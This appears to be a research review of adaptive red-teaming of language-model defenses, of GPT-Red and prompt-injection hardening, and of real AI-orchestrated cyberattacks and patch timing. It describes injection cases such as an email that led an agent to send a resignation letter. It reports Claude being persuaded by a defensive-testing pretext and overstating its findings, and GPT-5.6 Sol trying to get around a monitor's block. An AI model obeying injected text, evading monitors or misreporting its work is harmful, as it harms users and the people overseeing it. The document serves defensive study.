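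Live competitions can avoid this problem. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2 in a season of Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform, between May and August 2025. The 13 machines were new, and their solutions were not public during the season. The agent broke into 10 of them: all eight rated easy or medium, two of the three rated hard, and neither of the two in the top difficulty category. With newer models, it had taken control of 12 of 13 older machines. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as age, so the gap does not measure contamination.

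Contamination inflates scores with and without memory, so it should distort the difference between them less than the scores themselves. It can still shrink or widen that difference. A model that already knows the solution from training succeeds with or without memory, which makes memory seem useless. But if a saved note happens to remind the model of a published walkthrough, its success will look like the result of a lesson carried over from an earlier task.

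An agent's memory may also contain the answer to a test task. A survey by He and colleagues describes a test of GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given the official description and 7% without it. A stored entry describing a test vulnerability could therefore greatly affect the result. For this reason, Deng and colleagues kept walkthroughs and benchmark solutions out of PentestGPT v2's knowledge base. The expert entries in Co-RedTeam, which came partly from security databases, would need a similar check.

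### What a clean test would need

A clean test would let an agent practise on one set of targets, freeze its memory, and then test the agent on targets from different software projects. Researchers could build this test from CyberGym's tasks by splitting them so that no project appears in both sets. The test vulnerabilities should be newer than the training data of every model involved, including any model that writes the lessons.

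Researchers would then compare versions of the agent that have the same model, tools, attempts and token budget but different memories. All of them should keep their notes within each task. One would have no lessons from other targets, one would have its own lessons, one would have reference material written by people, and one would have the same amount of text from lessons about unrelated tasks. If irrelevant lessons helped as much as relevant ones, the benefit would come from something other than experience, such as more varied attempts.

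The test should also vary how much the new target differs from the old ones. An agent might first face another flaw in the same program, then the same type of flaw in a different program, and finally a different type of flaw. Existing benchmarks don't sort tasks finely enough for this. The results would matter to defenders because an attacker whose lessons carry over only within one program is mainly a danger to other organizations that run it.

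The targets have to be hard enough that the agent sometimes fails and long enough that it can use what it has learned. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 targets for each version of the agent. They would need fewer if every version attacked the same targets, but probably still more than the 33 in AutoPenBench or the 40 in CVE-Bench. They should also repeat the practice tasks in several orders, because the order affects what the agent learns. They should count the targets that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, since an average gain can hide failures caused by bad lessons.

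## Fixed defenses and defenses that are retrained

Hacking benchmarks keep their targets fixed while the agent learns, whereas tests of defenses for language models often keep the attacks fixed. In a static evaluation, a developer tests a new defense against jailbreaks or prompt injections that worked on earlier models and reports how many still succeed. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker revises its attacks in response to the defense until one works or the budget runs out.

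### Why a fixed list misleads

Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks. If its developer tests it with 500 attacks, there is about a 61% chance that none get through, and the developer would then report an attack success rate of zero. An attacker who tries 5,000 different attacks has more than a 99% chance of finding one that works, even without learning from the failed attempts. The attacker can then save that attack and reuse it until the filter changes.

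A developer usually learns less from a real list of attacks than from a random sample of them. The listed attacks are public, so the developer may have designed the defense around them, and the people who wrote them were trying to beat some other defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

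### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers did far better:

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
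| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
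| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | All cases tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defense |

The contrast with fixed attacks is clearest on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office agents that PIMiner also attacked. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks.

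Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so a lenient automated judge doesn't explain them. They warn against ranking the defenses by these numbers because the tests differed from one defense to another. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that required. Attackers facing filters could see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often couldn't. A filter that fails under these conditions may still stop someone who makes a few careless attempts, and they recommend filters for that purpose.

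They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all, an automated search in 69%, and the fixed attacks in none. This count favors a large group, because only one member has to succeed in each scenario.

Three of the 12 defenses trained a model on attacks that their developers had prepared in advance. Image recognition researchers had already found that this kind of training fails against adaptive attackers. Their models became meaningfully more robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

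### Training the attacker and the defender together

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An attacker trained this way tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI addressed this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model generate many different attack goals, each with its own automated check for success. They also rewarded the attacker for successful attacks whose style differed from its earlier ones.

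OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, trains against defenders that are also being trained. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, including Nasr, 2026) describes the process. In each round, the system picks one of several defender models and an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of files. It chooses a place where the defender will read outside content, such as an email or a web page, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and control of only that content. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the result.

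Only the final version of the attack counts. Automated checks give GPT-Red no reward if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. The system then updates the weights of both models.

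GPT-Red therefore learns within an episode from the record in its context, as PAIR does. Its weights retain what it learns across episodes, so it doesn't need a strategy library.

Wallace and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from learning within an episode, beyond what it gains from repeated attempts. An attacker with fixed weights made either N independent attempts on a defender or N sequential attempts in which it could see the earlier results. The sequential attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose. Memory studies need this kind of fair comparison, although the test covered only direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

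Training against an opponent that kept learning also improved both sides. GPT-Red's success rate during training repeatedly fell as a defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as it found another. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later. Defenders trained against this attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers with fixed weights. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against but did worse against others.

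Training against a single defender had a similar drawback, since the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. In an experiment with nine defenders, an early version of GPT-Red found attacks suited to each one that did not always work on the others. This supports the idea from the strategy-library experiments that models have individual weaknesses as well as shared ones.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

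To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI recreated the setting of a public prompt-injection competition from late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%.

Part of this gap comes from the chance to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI trained GPT-Red, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, and much better once it could query the target. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of queries, so the training also helped. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, and the competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how much a large group can find.

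Another test compares training an attacker's weights with letting it learn from experience alone. GPT-Red and an unmodified GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. Both could carry lessons between attempts and choose which task to try next. They progressed at about the same rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Each attacker had only three runs, but the result suggests that saved lessons do not replace better training.

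GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulation, then used it against the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker can prepare for a stateful target by practising on a simulation in this way. But this simulation closely resembled the live agent, and an outsider would have to build a replica without OpenAI's help.

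### Scores against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The attacker in that test had supplied the training data. GPT-5.6 failed more often in several tests that were further from its training:

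| Test of GPT-5.6 | Relation to its training | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the rebuilt competition | Same attacker, new scenarios | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | Same attacker, harder attacks or new tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Other attackers, old attacks | None |

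For the third test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one set of tasks from each area and all of agentic coding. The model resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case. Novelty explains only part of the failures, because the attacks were deliberately hard and some failures may be grading errors. But the model still failed against at least 11% of attacks from the same attacker, so the 0.05% figure is weak evidence of how it would do against a different one.

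The perfect result against human attacks calls for similar caution, because people wrote those attacks for older models and OpenAI only reran them. The same kind of static evaluation made Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign look strong.

GPT-Red has also had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks than on other attacks. It can change only one tool result or a small group of files at a time, so its scores are weaker evidence about attackers who control several sources at once. But GPT-Red has an advantage over outsiders because it sometimes sees everything the defender does after reading the attack, and it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. A defender's low failure rate against such a well-informed attacker is good evidence of progress on the attacks GPT-Red covers.

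TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks from attacks through tools and outside content. GPT-5.6 had higher failure rates against attacks through tools and outside content, which matter more for an agent that reads email from strangers.

### Later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the next model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%. The share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so that test has little room left to measure further progress.

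An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools from its competitions in early 2026. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a factor of about three.

The two measures differ, which may account for some of the gap. The rate over 15 attempts can fall more slowly than the rate per attempt, because repeated tries make up for a lower chance each time. For example, if an attack's chance of success fell from 50% to 10% per attempt, its chance of working at least once in 15 attempts would fall only from nearly 100% to 79%. A gap would also appear if training on GPT-Red helped most against GPT-Red. The Gray Swan attacks were a fixed list from before Astra's release, so an attacker who adapted to Astra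 would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

OpenAI also included unfamiliar attackers in its jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in its static tests came from an attacker whose output it had not used for training. In a separate test, attackers unlike those used in training could respond to the model over several messages, and OpenAI counted a success only if the model resisted every attack in the attacker's budget. Astra did better than its predecessors in both kinds of test, which is better evidence of general robustness than another good result against GPT-Red.

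The trend then partly reversed, so a newer model does not automatically keep the resistance of an older one. Mowshowitz (2026), citing the November system card, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and partly made up for them by adjusting both models' boundaries for refusing high-risk requests.

Safeguards outside the model can reduce attacks more than upgrading to a newer model does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* compares figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, prompt injections in a browser succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, and to zero across 129 environments when the model's extended reasoning was off. These figures again come from the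 developer's own tests, and most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored well in tests by their developers.

### How long a safeguard stays exposed

A safeguard is exposed from the moment an attacker has a working attack until a fix reaches every user. That period has three parts:

exposure = time to notice the attack + time to make a fix + time to deploy it

A simple model shows how exposure depends on the attacker's speed. Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a new attack after each fix, and the defender then needs E days to notice it, make a fix and deploy it. The attacker has a working attack for a share E/(A + E) of the time. If the attacker needs 30 days and the defender needs 10, the share is 25%. If a learning agent cuts the attacker's search to 3 days and the defender still needs 10, the share rises to 77%. To bring it back to 25%, the defender has to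 notice the attack and deploy a fix within one day.

In this model, exposure has to shrink in proportion to the attacker's search time, and faster repair alone may not achieve that. If the defender spends seven of the ten days noticing the attack, even an instant fix and deployment would leave the attacker with a working attack 70% of the time.

The model favors the defender because it assumes that the attacker starts searching only after a fix. An attacker with a strategy library may have several working attacks in reserve, so a fix for one would make only a single entry useless and cause almost no delay. To slow the attacker down, the defender has to block a whole class of attacks, including variants that nobody has used yet.

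A fixed release schedule adds delay. If a developer ships fixes only with a new model every 90 days, a fix finished on a random day waits 45 days on average. With weekly updates, the average wait is three and a half days. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 about two and a half months apart, so waiting for the next model would give an attacker plenty of time. A developer can usually change a filter, a monitoring rule or the model's standing instructions sooner than it can train and test a new model.

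An updated model is easier to deploy when it runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace the old version for everyone at once. Copies of an open-weight model don't change until each operator installs the new version.

### The response loop for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to shorten all three parts. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages in the user's accounts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find prompt injections against this agent. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

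The loop starts when a new class of attack succeeds. OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent against its best automated attacker, concentrating on attacks that still work. It also studies the attack records for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions in the model's context. It then ships the changes. By the December 2025 announcement, every Atlas user had the newly trained agent.

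The loop saves the most time when OpenAI finds an attack before anyone else does. The fix can then arrive before the attack causes harm. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage because it can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group independently found the class of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Criminals could have found it too, and would have had no reason to publish it.

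When outsiders attack first, OpenAI can have its own attacker imitate their techniques and use the results to improve the defense. In its announcement, OpenAI did not report how long it takes to notice an attack, develop a fix or deploy it. It expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI later used the same approach on its production models, using early versions of GPT-Red to help train each one from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 onward (the paper and the company's summary differ on which model was the first). On the hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

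### Learning a fix from a few examples

*Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* (2024) proposed a faster way to respond to a new jailbreak than retraining the main model. After a defender sees a new attack, a language model generates many similar ones, and the defender uses them to train a filter that screens requests before they reach the main model. The filter is meant to block the whole class of attacks while the attacker is still using the first few.

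With one observed example of each jailbreak strategy, the best version of this method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15, which indicates how quickly protection weakens as attacks become less like those the defender has seen.

This approach shortens the time needed to make a fix, and a filter is quick to deploy, but it does nothing until someone notices the first attack. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it rarely could go unnoticed for a long time. Adaptive attackers also got past all four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, at high rates, so a new filter may last only until attackers start working on it. The defender would then need a steady supply of new examples and filters.

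### Limits that need no warning

Some protections do not depend on recognizing an attack. If an agent cannot reach a user's bank account, no prompt injection, however new, can make it transfer money from that account. Such a limit does not have the usual exposure period, and the defender does not have to change it each time an attacker learns something.

OpenAI recommends that Atlas users run the agent while logged out of their accounts, or let it log in only to the sites a task requires. It also advises them to read the agent's confirmation requests carefully before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Finally, it recommends narrow tasks, because a broad instruction to deal with all of a user's email makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

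Asking the user for confirmation can prevent mistakes even when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask the user before acting cut its rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% in the relevant tests. The policy cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

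These tests measured mistakes, not resistance to prompt injection. The policy was also an instruction to the model, which a successful injection might cause it to ignore. A limit is stronger when something outside the model enforces it, but the enforcement has to be sound. In another of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked an action by the agent and told it to avoid similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by repeating a similar command, and exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check in 0.3% of runs, while Astra did neither.

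Limits reduce what an agent can do for its user. An agent that is logged out cannot answer the user's email, and one that asks for approval at every step saves little time. Users who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. The most useful limits therefore apply to a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to strangers.

### What frequent updates cost

A filter that is updated in response to every new attack may also block more ordinary requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests blocks about 10,000 ordinary requests a day, ten for each attack. Nasr and colleagues found that the detectors could not have caught many of the successful injections without flagging far more harmless text, and that they already had higher false-alarm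 rates than the other defenses.

Training the model itself can avoid some of this loss of usefulness. GPT-Red's defenders earned their reward only if they also completed the user's task, so refusing everything would have earned them nothing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests. Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained it to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high-risk, which spares most users the extra refusals but depends on flagging the right people.

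Each retrained model also needs testing against old attacks, as the regressions in GPT-6.2 show. For this reason, OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. An attacker with persistent memory can likewise store strategies that stopped working on one model and, with little effort, try them again on the next. An update that makes most of its notes obsolete could therefore make a few old ones useful again.

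The largest cost may be computing power. OpenAI used roughly as much to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest safety training run published so far. The company then had to train GPT-5.6 on the resulting attacks, and it plans to build stronger attackers for later models. A small developer can't match that spending and would have to rely more on filters, on limits, and on attacks that larger developers share.

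## Real intrusions and the time left to patch

Most software changes more slowly than a model that runs on its developer's own servers. After a vendor writes a patch, a change to the code that removes a flaw, thousands of organizations each have to install it. Until an organization does, an attacker can still use what it has saved about the flaw against that organization.

Investigators of real attacks can seldom show that an agent learned, because they can't see what the same attacker would have achieved without memory. They can sometimes show what the attacker kept. An agent may save its progress in the current campaign, such as the machines it has examined and the passwords it has found. Its operator may collect working exploits to use on later victims. The agent may also draw lessons from its own failures, as CyberEvolver does on benchmarks. The experiments on reflection loops and strategy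 libraries measured these lessons, which are the hardest of the three to find in a real case.

### A campaign that could stop and resume

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organizations by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. The trade publication MSSP Alert reported that people made four to six important decisions in each attempt and that a few of the attempts succeeded.

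The attackers' scaffold kept track of each attack and combined results from several sessions. Claude also wrote files that recorded the services it had found, the passwords it had collected, the techniques it had used and the attack's progress. These files let the attackers resume after an interruption or hand a victim over to another team.

This is saved progress, much like the database that PentestGPT v2 keeps for one target. A person could have reused the techniques in the notes elsewhere, but Anthropic does not report that Claude applied lessons from one victim to the next.

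Claude's notes could also be wrong, because it sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Peng and colleagues saw penetration-testing agents make a similar mistake by reporting incorrect flags. An attacker who saved such claims without checking them would carry the errors into later sessions.

### Maps, exploits and practice targets

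Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) has the clearest example of a real attacker adding a memory system to an agent. A suspected Chinese group attacked a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with HexStrike AI, an open-source scaffold that lets a model use hacking tools. The group combined it with Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts in a network and records when each fact was true. The agent used Graphiti's record of the target's exposed systems to decide which tool to run next.

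Here too, the memory stored the state of the attack. Google's analysts do not report whether it also stored explanations of failed attempts, or whether the group used anything it learned about the first target against the second.

The North Korean group APT45 was building a stock of exploits by sending an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts judged that the arsenal would have been impractical to manage without AI. Each working exploit stays useful as long as some victims have not installed the patch. But the arsenal can grow without the model getting any better at writing exploits.

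Other attackers gave a coding agent a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, which a Chinese bug-bounty platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. Google's analysts think this helps the model notice flaws it would otherwise overlook. They report no comparison with the same model without the collection, and Peng and colleagues found that broadly similar reference material often misled agents.

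Some attackers ran agents against deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them on real victims. This is the closest these reports come to describing practice. Google's analysts infer this purpose from the choice of tools and do not know how well the practice worked. Wei and colleagues' model of an attacker facing a stateful target, which retains information about past attempts, predicts this kind of preparation.

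An agent can also react to failure without saving anything for later. According to CyberInsider's account of Google's September 2026 report, attackers' agents could troubleshoot their own failures, and one criminal used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. To correct an error within those six hours, the agents needed only the text already in their context.

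### CyberStrikeAI and its case files

By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build such systems themselves. ARTEX, a free penetration-testing framework published in July, needs little more than a target and an objective. One agent divides the work into tasks and others carry them out. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the agents record machines, findings and progress in a shared graph, so each can use what the others discovered in the same operation. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release.

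CyberStrikeAI is a similar open-source platform. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) ("Not only ARTEX") examines three sets of servers that attackers used against organizations in Japan. The servers held tools, target lists, results and the attackers' command histories. In October 2026, the operator of one set used CyberStrikeAI to divide an attack among 44 agents, which handled everything from finding targets to stealing data and writing reports.

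According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the agents checked for real weaknesses at 19 or more organizations, at least 16 of them Japanese. The agents may have broken into fewer organizations than they targeted. For each organization, the platform produced a report in the same format and an index of evidence.

An operator could return to such a file weeks later and continue from the weaknesses it lists. Trend Micro's researchers do not report whether the agents consulted one organization's file while attacking another. CyberStrikeAI's developers also advertised a "replay" function, which could mean reviewing an old run or repeating it, neither of which would require the agents to learn from their failures.

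The other two sets of servers show that a person can supply the memory. In one case, a human attacker used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building during a 24-day campaign. In the other, the model only helped write tools and scripts. That operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 and already had methods for automating attacks and organizing evidence. Any learning from one campaign to the next could have been the operator's alone.

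In November, the security company Kaspersky described another campaign that used CyberStrikeAI, this one against educational organizations in Africa and Latin America. The attackers went from exploring a network to controlling all of it. The same month, Italy's cyber incident team warned that agents in this class of tools could adapt their own modules and write new code during an attack to evade defenses. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than a list of discovered machines, but the published part of the warning does not establish whether the agents kept those changes for the next attack.

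The Chinese company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the free version at the end of November because of the attacks. By then, other users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project, and some remain available. Attackers can therefore still use the tool and add features to it, including better memory.

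### How exploit_agent learns from patches

In November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent, which its analysts had found on an exposed server. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes this was the first attack run by AI without a human at any stage. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, makes the narrower claim that the system turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help.

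Neither account rules out that a person set up the system. A configuration file contained instructions in Russian on where to enter the access keys for the language models. Google did not attribute the operation to a named group or a state.

The system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. It identifies the flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data, and other evidence pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held separate tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from other kinds of attack. The published accounts don't give the number of victims or the share of exploits that worked.

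None of these accounts mentions exploit_agent learning from its own attempts, and it may not need to. Each patch shows it roughly where to look, so it can attack a new flaw even with an empty memory. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that Google's analysts think attackers may find working from patches more efficient than searching for unknown flaws.

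A software patch stops an exploit only on systems where someone has installed it, and it helps attackers find the flaw on all the others.

Google also pointed out how easily attackers can add new exploits to frameworks like these. That would produce a growing stock of exploits, whether or not the agents learn anything. The reports differ in what they establish:

| Case | Saved progress | Growing stock of exploits | Lessons the agent drew |
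|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Yes, across sessions | Not reported | Not reported |
| HexStrike AI with Graphiti, May 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| APT45, May 2026 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| ARTEX, from July 2026 | Yes, shared among agents | Not reported | Not reported |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October 2026 | Yes, a file for each target | Not reported | Not reported |
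| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Not reported | Writes new exploits, but not known to keep them | Not reported |

The last column is weak evidence that attackers' agents do not learn. Investigators usually look for the victims, the way in and the people responsible, so they may ignore a file of lessons. Several of these cases came to light because the attackers left their servers exposed, and more careful attackers may run more advanced systems that nobody has seen.

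### Many targets instead of many lessons

Some attackers can succeed without memory because they don't care which victims they get. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who sent agents to attack more than 1,200 websites starting September 25. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The models cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in.

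The agents therefore succeeded at about one site in 12, and each site cost about $4 to attack. A memory system that raised the success rate by a quarter would have given the hacker about 25 more victims. The hacker could have gained as many by attacking 300 more websites, for about $1,250, if those sites were no better protected. Memory is more useful to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry and cannot switch to an easier target.

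Tools for such broad attacks are now common. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) covers an investigation of servers active since October. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of another framework, PentAGI, though some of these may be used for authorized testing.

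### More zero-days and many broken exploits

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about it or has a patch. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of 8 per month in 2025.

An increase this large would rarely happen by chance if zero-days occurred independently. At an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 400 months. But zero-days can cluster, for instance when one group uses several flaws in the same campaign, so a single high month is less surprising than that calculation suggests. Better detection could also raise the count.

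AI probably contributed to the increase, but the August total does not show by how much, because it does not separate zero-days found with AI from others. It also does not show whether attackers' agents used memory. In May, Google's analysts reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed criminals had developed with AI. Its code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google worked with the vendor to fix the flaw, possibly before the criminals had used the exploit.

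Many AI-written exploits also fail. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them.

These failures hinder attackers less than they might seem to, because an agent with a copy of the vulnerable software can test each exploit and discard the broken ones. If 300 exploits appeared and only 1% worked, the attacker would still have three that worked. Defenders also have to spend time on the broken exploits to find out which threats are real.

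The automated tools also "trade stealth for velocity", according to Google's analysts, and the unusual traffic and code they leave behind make them easier to detect. An agent that tries everything in quick succession may be efficient on a benchmark with no defenders, but on a monitored network each failed attempt could alert someone. The analysts expect later tools to be stealthier. Remembering which actions had set off an alarm could help an agent avoid detection, but none of the reported cases includes such a record.

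### From disclosure to attack

Two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, show how little time defenders may have. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of their disclosure, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations, probably using AI-written exploits. Riley reports that in one case the attackers went from their first foothold to full control of the network within minutes.

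PaperCut is one case, and reporters tend to choose fast ones, but broader measurements also showed the time from patch to exploitation falling rapidly before the agent frameworks appeared. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, put the average at 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 and at five days for those exploited in 2023. It did not attribute the decline to AI.

Organizations have taken weeks to install patches, much longer than the days attackers have needed to exploit flaws. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after patches were released to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In the 2025 edition, the median was 32 days for flaws in network edge devices, such as VPN gateways, and organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws over the year. The Mandiant and Verizon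 figures cover different sets of flaws, so the difference between them does not measure how long systems were exposed.

Official patching deadlines from those years also allowed weeks. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting, normally within two weeks, though it could set a shorter deadline for a serious risk. Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certification scheme, gave organizations 14 days to install patches for critical and high-risk flaws. An organization could have met either deadline for PaperCut and still been vulnerable for ten days after GreyNoise saw the campaign.

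In April 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted the head of Google's threat intelligence group on the urgency for organizations to "patch very quickly". She added that fully agentic mass attacks were not yet widespread. Within seven months, Google had reported on exploit_agent.

### How often to install updates

The vendor makes the fix, but the organization that runs the software decides how long deployment takes. The next table assumes that the organization installs all waiting patches on a fixed schedule and that vendors release them on random days. It shows how many patches would still be uninstalled when an exploit appears, and the average days of exposure that would follow, taken over all patches.

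| Patches installed | Exploit one day after the patch | Exploit four days after the patch |
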